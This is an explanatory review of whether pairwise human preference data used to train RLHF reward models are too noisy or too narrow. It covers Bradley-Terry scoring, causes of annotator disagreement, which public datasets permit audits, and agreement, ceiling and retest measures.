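# Testing whether pairwise human preference data are too noisy or too narrow to train reward models

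## How pairwise choices become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgements of their responses. In its most common form, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a pairwise comparison. Developers collect thousands of comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second AI model that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

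Comparisons are useful where no answer key exists. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that it is far easier to say which of two poems is better than to write a good one. But the method assumes that the choices contain a consistent signal and that people other than the annotators would share it. Researchers can test both assumptions, and the tests are easier to understand once one knows how training uses a single choice.

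### From the annotator's screen to the assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data for its early assistant. A crowdworker wrote a message in a chat window, received two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The worker also marked how strong the preference was, on a scale that, according to Lambert, had eight points and no neutral middle. The researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest strength and treated all the others as wins of equal weight, so the dataset recorded strong and mild preferences identically.

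For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into all its possible pairs. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, but because they all come from one person in one sitting, they provide much less information than comparisons from 36 separate people would. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it learned the particular examples instead of the general pattern.

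The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each item one score, *r*, and makes the chance that item *i* beats item *j* depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If *i* scores 0.405 more than *j*, the chance that *i* wins is 1/(1 + e^(−0.405)), which is about 1/1.667, or 60%. A gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the observed preferences as a noisy reflection of each item's underlying strength. This is a substantial assumption, because it does not allow for two groups of people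 who consistently want different things.

In a reward model the score comes from a neural network that reads the prompt *x* and a response *y*. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which for one comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *y_w* is the response the annotator chose and *y_l* the one the annotator rejected. Suppose the network puts response A 0.405 above response B. The loss is 0.51 if the annotator chose A and 0.92 if the annotator chose B. If ten annotators judge the pair and six choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 0.405, where the predicted chance matches the vote. With only one annotator there is no such resting point, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Any restraint has to come from other comparisons of similar responses, or from limits on the training itself.

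In the last stage, which doesn't involve annotators, Ouyang and colleagues gave the assistant new prompts, had the reward model score its responses, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. What the reward model learned from the comparisons, including any mistakes, therefore influences responses that no annotator has compared. Bai and colleagues checked their scores against choices held back from training and found that, for a model trained only on helpfulness data, the score gaps predicted the choices very well. They concluded that people would prefer the trained assistant at a predictable rate if those people were "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". They also found that the scores became unreliable when training pushed them much higher.

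### Four reasons why recorded choices differ

When A beats B in one record and loses to B in another, the simplest explanation is that there are too few observations. If 60% of all choices in a population favour A, two people picked at random will disagree 48% of the time, and a majority of three will favour B about 35% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake. With 100 votes, the chance that B leads falls below 2%. Collecting more votes solves this problem. It doesn't remove the other three causes, but it makes their combined effect easier to measure.

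Another possibility is label noise, which is variation in the recorded choices that does not reflect a stable preference. Annotators click the wrong button, guess, or skim a long response. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, built this into its formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. The predicted probability of a choice then never rises above 95%, which limits how much a single mistaken choice can add to the training loss.

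A person may also answer carefully and still answer differently next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that this is common for questions about values. People asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, and in other experiments people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher. The paper separates "non-attitudes", where there was no preference to record and the answer is in effect noise, from preferences that people construct on the spot out of whatever seems relevant. Constructed preferences carry some information, so Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak one, such as picking A in 75% of contexts, can be defensible. They also grant that many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better,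 probably rest on stable preferences.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that reinforcement learning developed around control problems, in which the same action in the same situation earns the same reward. Human preferences fit this assumption badly because they change over time, and a reward model fitted to last month's choices does not reflect later changes.

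The remaining cause is heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between people in what they prefer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found substantial disagreement on about 39% and 24% of pairs, respectively. They read samples of these pairs and traced over 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity and vague prompts. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. They inferred these causes from the text, which cannot show whether an annotator who chose the short answer would choose it again. The finding makes it plausible that heterogeneity is widespread, with some people reliably preferring longer answers and others shorter ones, but it doesn't measure how much of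 the disagreement would persist.

Annotators can also disagree consistently without holding different values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both will be consistent, and clearer instructions might make them agree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, likewise separates causes in the data, the task and the annotator, and warns that they interact.

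### Why a label cannot reveal its cause

A single label records only which response won, so a slip, a passing mood and a lifelong conviction can all produce the same label. Even an unlimited supply of labels would not separate these causes if each label came from an unidentified person who had to pick a side. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that such data determine only the overall lean towards A or B. The share of disagreement that would persist and the share of people with no real preference can each vary widely without changing the votes.

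For example, if three populations each give A exactly 60% of the votes, a Bradley-Terry model fits the same score gap of 0.405 to each.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
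| 20% of people always pick A and the rest see no difference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The votes alone give only the first column, which is the same in every row. Asking the same person twice gives the second column, and letting people abstain gives the last. Saravanan and colleagues showed that the gap between the first two columns is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement, the variance between people in their average choice. Averaging away the variation makes sense in the first population, but in the second it would overrule 40% of people.

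The proof assumes that a given annotator's two answers are independent. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are. Repeating a question also doesn't show whether a changed answer was a slip or a change of mind. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show which of the three populations real annotators resemble.

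### Community-specificity

All four causes concern differences among the people who did the labelling. A dataset with none of these causes can still be a poor training target for people outside that group. Community-specificity is the degree to which preferences recorded in one group fail to hold in others. It differs from heterogeneity. If people in every community disagreed about length in the same proportions, there would be heterogeneity but no community-specificity. If instead one community almost unanimously preferred short answers while another preferred long ones, annotators hired from the first would agree closely, but we couldn't infer the second community's preference from their labels.

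Influential preference datasets have come from small groups of people. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data when the team reviewed its most prolific workers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and wrote that their method aligned the assistant to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Their reward models, when trained on data from four-fifths of the labelers, predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training set. This small drop is good evidence that the models had not merely learned the habits of individuals. However, all the labelers came from the same hired team, so the result is weak evidence about people whom OpenAI would not have recruited.

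### Leaderboard data and reward-model data

Much of the research on the reliability of comparisons concerns leaderboards, which rank AI models using many comparisons of their responses. The best known is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where members of the public vote for one of two responses. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score. Reward models use the same formula, but their data are structured very differently.

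*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites an Arena dataset with more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. With that many comparisons, chance moves a model's win rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. Reward-model datasets instead compare individual responses, and a typical response appears in one comparison. A dataset with N responses therefore has about N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to N log N.

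A reward model can use labels that are individually weak evidence because it learns from features that responses share. Imagine 10,000 comparisons in which one response is longer than the other, and annotators choose the longer one 55% of the time. Each label is barely better than a coin toss as evidence about its own pair, but together they leave little doubt that the annotators tend to favour longer responses. Random errors largely cancel out across this many comparisons, but shared habits remain, so if the annotators favoured length because they were in a hurry, the reward model will still learn to score longer responses higher.

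A stable leaderboard does not show that individual labels are reliable. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the labels that crowdworkers and screened experts gave to the same pairs in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six AI models in the dataset in the same order. The reversals mostly cancelled out when Jha averaged them over each model's many comparisons, but a reward model is trained on the individual pairs.

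Even the stability of the ranking was partly luck, because two neighbouring models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and Jha put the chance of a swap between them at 38%. With ten evenly spaced models, the same differences between the pools would have an 86% chance of displacing at least one. This extrapolation is based on six models and assumes that their shifts are independent, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. Whatever the exact figure, a ranking can stay the same simply because the models are far apart.

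Conversely, an unstable leaderboard is a reason to distrust claims about which model is first, but it isn't enough reason to discard the labels. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of votes can change which models lead an Arena-style ranking. If the top two models are almost equally good, their order will depend on a few votes, however careful the voters were. The full set of votes may still separate both models clearly from the weaker ones and teach a reward model what people like in a response.

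### What to test, and in what order

Testing a preference dataset therefore means asking whether its signal is strong enough and whose signal it is. The tests of strength come first, and they check how often annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier answers, which items the data cannot rule out as best, and whether a few comparisons decide the ranking. The later tests check whether one set of scores can represent all the annotators and whether preferences recorded in one group hold in another.

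This order matters because two noisy samples from the same group will differ by chance, so a difference between groups means little until one knows how large a difference noise alone would produce. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should ask whether responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Low agreement should not end the inquiry, though. The second population in the table disagrees on 48% of its votes without any noise, and an auditor who stopped at that number would discard choices that reflect clear preferences.

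## Which preference datasets can be tested for noise or narrowness

Developers can train a reward model with only prompts and a chosen and rejected response for each, and many public datasets contain little else. To test the data for noise or narrowness, an auditor also has to know how many people judged each pair, who they were and whether the release kept their answers separate. This information depends on how the data were collected, and an auditor can rarely fill in gaps afterwards.

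### What each test needs

Measuring agreement requires labels from at least two people on the same pair. HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, is large but has only one label per pair, from the crowdworker who held the conversation, so it can't be used to measure agreement. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) describes 34,000 of its comparisons as 20% of the dataset, which implies a total of about 170,000.

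Most of OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, in which labellers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, also have a single label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) kept only the pairs with two or more labels, which left 3,217 pairs with an average of 7.6 labels each. An auditor can measure agreement on those pairs, but the result applies to the rest of the dataset only if OpenAI chose them for repeated labelling more or less at random.

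Retest measures need the same person to judge the same pair twice, with enough time in between to forget the first answer. None of the collection procedures described below includes this step, so an auditor would have to collect retest data separately.

If the release gives each annotator an anonymous code, an auditor can run many other tests. They can see whether a few people supplied most of the labels, and can compare one person's choices across many pairs to check, for example, whether that person reliably chooses the longer response.

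Comparing groups requires a record of which group each annotator belongs to. The comparison is most convincing when both groups judged the same pairs, and it helps to have more than two people from each group. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair, so when the two members of a group disagreed, there was no majority and the analyst had to invent a rule for deciding the group's preference. Jha tried several rules, and the share of pairs on which the two groups chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. The 9.2% quoted earlier doesn't depend on such a rule, because it covers only pairs on which each group was unanimous.

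Group labels can also mislead. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations in which users chose among four responses. The models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. But almost all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated users, so the data can't show whether the gap reflects their education or how they were recruited.

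Finally, a ranking needs linked comparisons. If annotators only compare A with B and C with D, no number of votes will show whether A is better than C. A typical response appears in only one comparison, so auditors usually rank the AI models that wrote the responses. Chatbot Arena is well suited to this because its votes link the models closely. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, report that its January 2024 data contain 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, which is too few to learn much about any individual.

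### What the main datasets contain

Few datasets meet several of these requirements at once. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists HelpSteer3, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 as datasets with several annotators per pair and many split votes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA added direct comparisons to HelpSteer2, which originally contained only ratings.

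| Dataset | Size and labels | Who labelled, and what is known about them | Tests it permits | Tests already run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | About 170,000 pairs, one label each | Crowdworkers | Predicting held-out choices | Held-out prediction (Bai and colleagues) |
| OpenAI summarisation comparisons | 3,217 pairs with two or more labels; one label on most others | OpenAI's labelers | Agreement, on the pairs with several labels | Matching vote shares with several reward models (Halpern and colleagues) |
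| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs after filtering; usually three to five labels each | Scale AI annotators; strength of preference and written reasons | Agreement | Agreement before and after filtering (Wang and colleagues) |
| HelpSteer3 | Several labels per pair | Several annotators per pair | Agreement | Modelling the spread of opinion (Fang and colleagues) |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs, four labels each | Two crowdworkers and two screened experts per pair | Agreement; comparing pools on the same pairs; ranking six models | All three (Zhang and colleagues; Jha) |
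| MT-Bench | 3,355 votes | The benchmark's authors and recruited experts | Comparing pools on 292 shared items; ranking six models | Both (Jha) |
| PRISM | 57,900 pairs from 27,200 turns | About 1,400 participants; 77 facts about each | Comparing groups on different items; ranking 21 models | What reward models memorise (Verhoeven and colleagues) |
| Community Alignment (balanced English subset) | 137,000 pairs from 45,800 turns | About 770 users; 28 facts about each | Comparing groups, partly on shared responses | What reward models memorise (Verhoeven and colleagues) |
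| Chatbot Arena | 240,000 votes by January 2024 | About 90,000 members of the public | Ranking stability | Removing a few votes (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*) |
| Stanford Human Preferences; ComPRed | One preference per pair, inferred from votes on comments | Reddit users; the community is known | Comparing communities on different items | Comparing communities |

A dataset can contain less independent evidence than its number of pairs suggests. In Community Alignment, each choice among four responses produces three pairs because the chosen response beats each of the others, so 45,800 turns yield 137,000 pairs. Resampling these pairs as if they were independent will underestimate the uncertainty, so it is safer to resample whole turns or, better still, whole users.

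The preference labels in Stanford Human Preferences and ComPRed were inferred from the votes that comments received within a Reddit community, whereas annotators for the other datasets compared two responses side by side. Each label summarises a community's votes without showing how much its members disagreed. Two communities also seldom vote on the same comments, so a difference between them may come from the questions they discuss.

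Wang and colleagues had already removed much of the disagreement from the data behind the HelpSteer2-Preference figures. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar scores, averaged them and rounded the result. If four people gave −3, 1, 1 and 2, the researchers would drop the −3 and record Response 2 as slightly better.

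They then removed the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest scores were more than two points apart. They also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, so a pair could be removed even though two out of three annotators agreed on the winner. This filtering may be sensible for training, but it also raises measured agreement from moderate to strong, so the raw scores are a better starting point for testing how noisy the annotators were.

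### Why PRISM and the original HelpSteer2 are excluded

Jha tried to compare annotator pools on PRISM and on the original HelpSteer2 as well, and could use neither.

PRISM records a lot about its participants, which can help in studying narrowness. But each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judge the same item. This makes it impossible to measure agreement between participants and harder to interpret differences between groups. If older participants preferred longer answers, for instance, the reason might be that they asked questions that needed longer answers.

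PRISM can still support some tests if the auditor treats the AI models as the items. In the opening turn of each conversation, participants judged an average of 3.75 responses from a pool of 21 models. Their choices therefore link the models through comparisons and reveal several related preferences of the same person. Community Alignment avoids part of PRISM's problem because different users annotated some of the same responses. Verhoeven and colleagues used this overlap to estimate how strongly users preferred one response to another.

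In the original HelpSteer2, several people rated each response, but the released data contain averaged ratings and no annotator identities. On a scale from 0 to 4, a published helpfulness score of 2 could mean that three annotators all gave a 2, or that they gave 0, 2 and 4.

The exclusion applies to the averaged files, but individual ratings also exist. Halpern and colleagues used ratings from three to five annotators per pair, and Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in the same dataset. Halpern and colleagues report 21,000 preference pairs but only about 11,000 prompts with two responses each, so 21,000 is probably the number of responses.

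Even individual ratings are an imperfect substitute for direct choices. Wang and colleagues found that annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had equal helpfulness scores. An auditor who converts ratings into comparisons would record all of these pairs as ties.

### What pairwise votes leave out

More labels and better records would solve many of these problems, but some questions can't be answered from separate pairwise votes. For example, as the previous section described, anonymous votes don't show whether conflicting choices reflect persistent disagreement or inconsistency.

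Fang and colleagues prove a related result for reward models that predict both an average score for a response and the spread of opinion around it: pairwise votes cannot determine the absolute size of that spread. Suppose such a model gives response A an average of 1 and response B an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. It predicts that A wins 76% of the time. If we double both averages and both standard deviations, the prediction is still 76%. They solve this by adding two labels to each response, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. In their experiments, reward models and AI judges supplied these labels. An auditor who wanted to know how much people disagree would need people to supply them.

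*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further limit, which affects two common measures of disagreement, rank variance and divisiveness. Rank variance is the variance in an item's position across people's rankings of all the items. Divisiveness compares an item's standing in two camps, people who prefer it to a given rival and people who don't. For each rival, one takes the difference between the average number of items it beats in each camp, then averages these differences over all possible rivals.

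Two hypothetical populations rank a short, a medium and a long answer. In the mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the split population, half the people rank the answers short, medium, long, and the other half rank them long, medium, short.

| | Mixed population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on any pair of answers | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Share ranking the medium answer first | 33% | 0% |
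| Rank variance of short, medium, long | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Divisiveness of short, medium, long | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 2, 0, 2 |

Pairwise votes can't distinguish these populations, however many people vote. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three answers the same score for both. But the medium answer might be a good compromise in the split population, where it is everyone's second choice, and it has no special position in the mixed one.

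The formula for rank variance shows what is missing. Write *p_ab* for the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, *p_ac* for the share who prefer *a* to *c*, and *p_abc* for the share who rank *a* above both. With three items,

$$\text{Var}(a)=p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})+p_{ac}(1-p_{ac})+2\,(p_{abc}-p_{ab}\,p_{ac})$$

Pairwise votes give us everything except *p_abc*. For the short answer, *p_abc* is one third in the mixed population and one half in the split one, which gives variances of 0.67 and 1. To find *p_abc*, we need to know whether the people who prefer the short answer to the medium one are the same people who prefer it to the long one.

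Rank variance and divisiveness also respond differently to minorities. In a 15-item example, Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare an item that half the population ranks first and half ranks last with one that 5% rank first and 95% rank last. The rank variance falls from 49 to 9.31, but the divisiveness is 14 in both cases. Divisiveness is therefore better for detecting a small group with strongly opposed preferences, and rank variance for measuring how evenly the population divides.

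Pairwise votes are sufficient, however, under either of two assumptions. One is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings by giving each item a single strength. The other is single-peaked preferences, where the items lie along a known line, such as length, and each person likes items less the further they are from a personal favourite. In the example above, the 50–50 votes imply that a third of people rank the medium answer first under Plackett-Luce, but that nobody does under single-peaked preferences. An auditor who relies on either assumption therefore needs evidence for it from outside the pairwise votes.

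The alternative is to ask each person at least two linked questions, such as comparing *a* with *b* and then the winner with *c*. This adds little work per person but can require many people. By the paper's formula, it takes about 31,000 people to estimate the share who would pick each item as the best of each set of three, given six items in total, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Asking people to fully rank larger sets reduces the number of people needed but gives each person more work.

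Three items aren't always enough either. The paper proves that, for any group size, there are populations whose rankings look identical in groups of up to that many items but differ in groups with one more. It also assumes that voters answer without error. Three-item data cannot show whether people in the mixed population hold stable opinions or rank the answers at random.

### How many times to ask each person

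Aiyer and Shao work out how many repetitions are needed to rank AI models by the average value that people get from them. They assume that each person gets a value between 0 and 1 from a model's response to a task, and that the person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model whose score gap is *β* times the difference in value. A larger *β* means that the person chooses the more valuable response more consistently.

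One vote per person can give the wrong ranking, even with unlimited people. Suppose *β* is 5. Seventy percent of people value A more than B by 0.3 and therefore choose A 82% of the time. The other 30% value B more than A by 0.9 and choose A only 1% of the time. A wins 58% of the votes, but the average difference in value is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.06, so B is better on average. The vote share doesn't fully reflect the minority's stronger preference, because people who already choose B 99% of the time can hardly choose it more often.

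If we ask each person repeatedly, we can estimate their individual win rates and convert these back into differences in value. Limiting each estimated difference to the possible range from −1 to 1 and then averaging across people gives a biased result. For a person whose true difference is 1, errors can only lower the estimate, and averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias. If *Δ* is the smallest gap in average value between two models, this method can need a number of repetitions proportional to 1/*Δ*², so halving the gap can quadruple the repetitions needed.

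Aiyer and Shao give better methods, in which the number of repetitions needed grows only with log(1/*Δ*). One adjusts how wins are converted to scores. If a person chooses A in all four comparisons, the usual log-odds estimate is infinite, but this method uses 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08, divided by *β*. It corrects other results similarly, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as repetitions increase.

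They also prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. One answer per person reveals only the average win rate in the population. Two answers also reveal how much win rates vary between people, which distinguished the populations in the previous section's table. Each further repetition adds one more detail about the distribution, but two populations can always match on the details measured so far and still have opposite rankings by average value. The smaller the gap, the more repetitions it takes to rule this out.

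The number also depends on *β*, so it can be large even though it grows logarithmically. The paper's formula limits the bias after ten repetitions to about 0.02 when *β* is 1, but when *β* is 5, as in the example, the limit is larger than the whole range of possible values, so it guarantees nothing. Repetition reveals least about people who almost always give the same answer, since ten identical choices cannot show whether their preference is strong or very strong.

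Another of the methods can still keep the average number of comparisons per person low. It chooses the number of repetitions for each person at random, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times, and it gives the longer runs extra weight because they are rare. In simulations with gaps between 0.06 and 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person.

All of this matters only if average value is the right target, which the paper leaves open. Values must also be comparable between people, so that 0.3 means the same for everyone. A developer who only wants to know which model wins more often can use one vote per person.

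No one has tested the methods on real annotators yet. Aiyer and Shao used fully synthetic populations, and also built simulated users from Arena data by grouping prompts into 30 clusters and fitting separate model scores to each. The better methods still worked when preferences varied more, while the obvious method often needed many more repetitions. But the simulated users answered independently every time, and real people who remember their earlier choices may not.

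## Measuring how noisy the labels are

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest test of consistency is raw agreement, which is how often two annotators pick the same winner when they judge the same pair of responses.

Measured agreement depends a great deal on which answers the annotators could give. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared AI-generated research ideas could call a tie. Two people gave the same answer 44% of the time but chose opposite winners in 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other didn't. If the researchers had forced a choice and the person who saw a tie had guessed, roughly half of these cases would have become agreements. Two AI judges gave the same answer 82% of the time and chose opposite winners in 7% of cases, so they differed from the people mainly in how they used ties. Where annotators can call a tie, it is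 best to report separately how often they give the same answer and how often they choose opposite winners.

Some agreement is also luck, since two people tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement we would expect if the two annotators answered independently but each kept their own overall rate of choosing each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each choose the left-hand response half the time, *p_e* is 0.5, and 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. If both choose the left-hand response 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so even 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. Most preference datasets are close to the first case because the better response appears on the left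 or right more or less at random. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two annotators.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a version called quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On their scale from −3 to 3, a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. The raw scores had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Filtering before release raised it to 0.843 and then 0.878, but the filtering selected for agreement, so only 0.489 measures how much the annotators agreed. Zhang and colleagues report lower values for unfiltered data, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each preference from the gap between two ratings.

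We cannot infer from a weighted kappa how often annotators picked the same winner. Suppose two annotators choose the same winner on 75% of pairs, and both score the same half of the pairs as strong preferences (3 or −3) and the other half as slight ones (1 or −1). The weighted kappa is 0.9 if they disagree about the winner only on slight pairs, but 0.1 if they disagree only on strong ones. Standard Bradley-Terry training uses only the winner, so an auditor who has the individual scores should also calculate how often the annotators chose the same winner.

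### The ceiling that agreement implies

Agreement between annotators limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Suppose that, for every pair, each annotator picks the response that most people prefer with probability *p*. Two annotators agree if both pick it or neither does:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Suppose two annotators each independently pick the majority view with probability *p* on every pair. If they agree 68% of the time, *p* is 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reward model that predicted the majority view on every pair would still get one fresh label in five wrong, so a model that scores 75% on such labels is only five percentage points below the best achievable score.

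*TripScore* (2025), which trains AI models to plan trips, applies the same reasoning to a task with three possible answers. With *K* possible answers and mistakes spread evenly across the wrong ones, the second term becomes (1 − *p*)²/(*K* − 1). The annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that each chose the right answer 83.9% of the time. An AI judge agreed with individual annotators 60.3% of the time, but its estimated accuracy is 68.9% after accounting for the annotators' errors.

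Both calculations assume that *p* is the same for every item, but usually some comparisons are easy and others are close to a coin toss. Suppose everyone agrees on 36% of pairs and guesses on the other 64%. Two annotators will again agree 68% of the time (36% + 32%), but now the best possible model also predicts only 68% of fresh labels. The ceiling always lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula, so 68% agreement implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%.

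Having more annotators per item can narrow this range. If *p* were the same for every item in *TripScore*, all three annotators would be expected to agree on 59.2% of items, and they agreed on 59.0%. A mixture of unanimous items and pure guesses would have given 62%, so the equal-*p* assumption seems reasonable there. When annotators must choose between only two options, this check needs at least four annotators per pair, because with three, the pairwise agreement rate determines the three-way agreement rate whatever the mix of items.

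Another common way to estimate the ceiling is to count how often individuals side with the majority, but this can give a figure that is much too high. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that listeners who compared clips from commercial speech systems matched the majority 76.4% of the time. But when the researchers split the fifteen listeners for each pair into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time. The 76.4% figure excludes pairs without a clear majority and counts each listener's own vote as part of the majority. Fifteen people choosing at random would match their own majority about 60% of the time, even with the close pairs included.

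*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by using half of each item's annotators to estimate the ceiling and the other half to test the model. It treats a model score above the ceiling as a warning that the estimate is wrong or that the model has seen the test labels, not as evidence of superhuman judgement.

The ceiling applies to predicting a single fresh label. If *p* is 0.8, the majority of five annotators matches the wider majority view 94% of the time, so a good model can predict majority labels more accurately than individual ones. The ceiling also assumes that the model gives a response the same score for everyone. In a population where 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, such a model can't exceed 60%, but a model that knew each person's preferences could reach 100%.

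A reliable average also does not show that the ceiling is high. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in AI responses. When the researchers estimated overall preferences from random halves of the data, they got almost identical results, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. They caution that this shows the average is reproducible but does not define a ceiling on performance.

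### Asking the same person again

Low agreement between people could come from label noise or from real differences in their preferences. Retesting the same people helps separate the two. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a good design for this, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were instead of choosing the one they preferred. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. To check attention, the researchers also included 48 pairs of identical responses, and the annotators gave 46 of them the highest similarity score.

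Reversing the order matters because an annotator who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. Annotators may have had a similar habit in HelpSteer2-Preference, where Response 2 won 41.6% of the time and Response 1 won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured whichever response they read last. A retest with reversed order would test the second explanation.

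Retests of preferences between AI responses are rare, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small one. The researchers recruited people online and generated two responses to each person's past ChatGPT queries, one using stored personal information and one without it. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
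|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These figures come from a very small sample. If all 75 judgements were independent, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the true range is wider because only ten people made the judgements. The gap between strong and slight preferences is about 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points, so chance could explain it. Participants could also answer "about the same", and the study counted a move from a slight preference to a tie as a failure to repeat the choice, so the 24 failures were not all reversals. In the main study, people called ties 18% of the time. Someone who answered at random but called ties at that rate would pick the same side again only 41% of the time, so 68% is further above chance than it first appears.

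The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. The ceiling formula also works for retests if *p* is the chance that a person picks the response they usually prefer. A repeat rate of 73.9% then gives a ceiling between 73.9% and 84.6%. The model might have been close to this ceiling or about 12 points below it, and a retest of this size is not enough to determine which.

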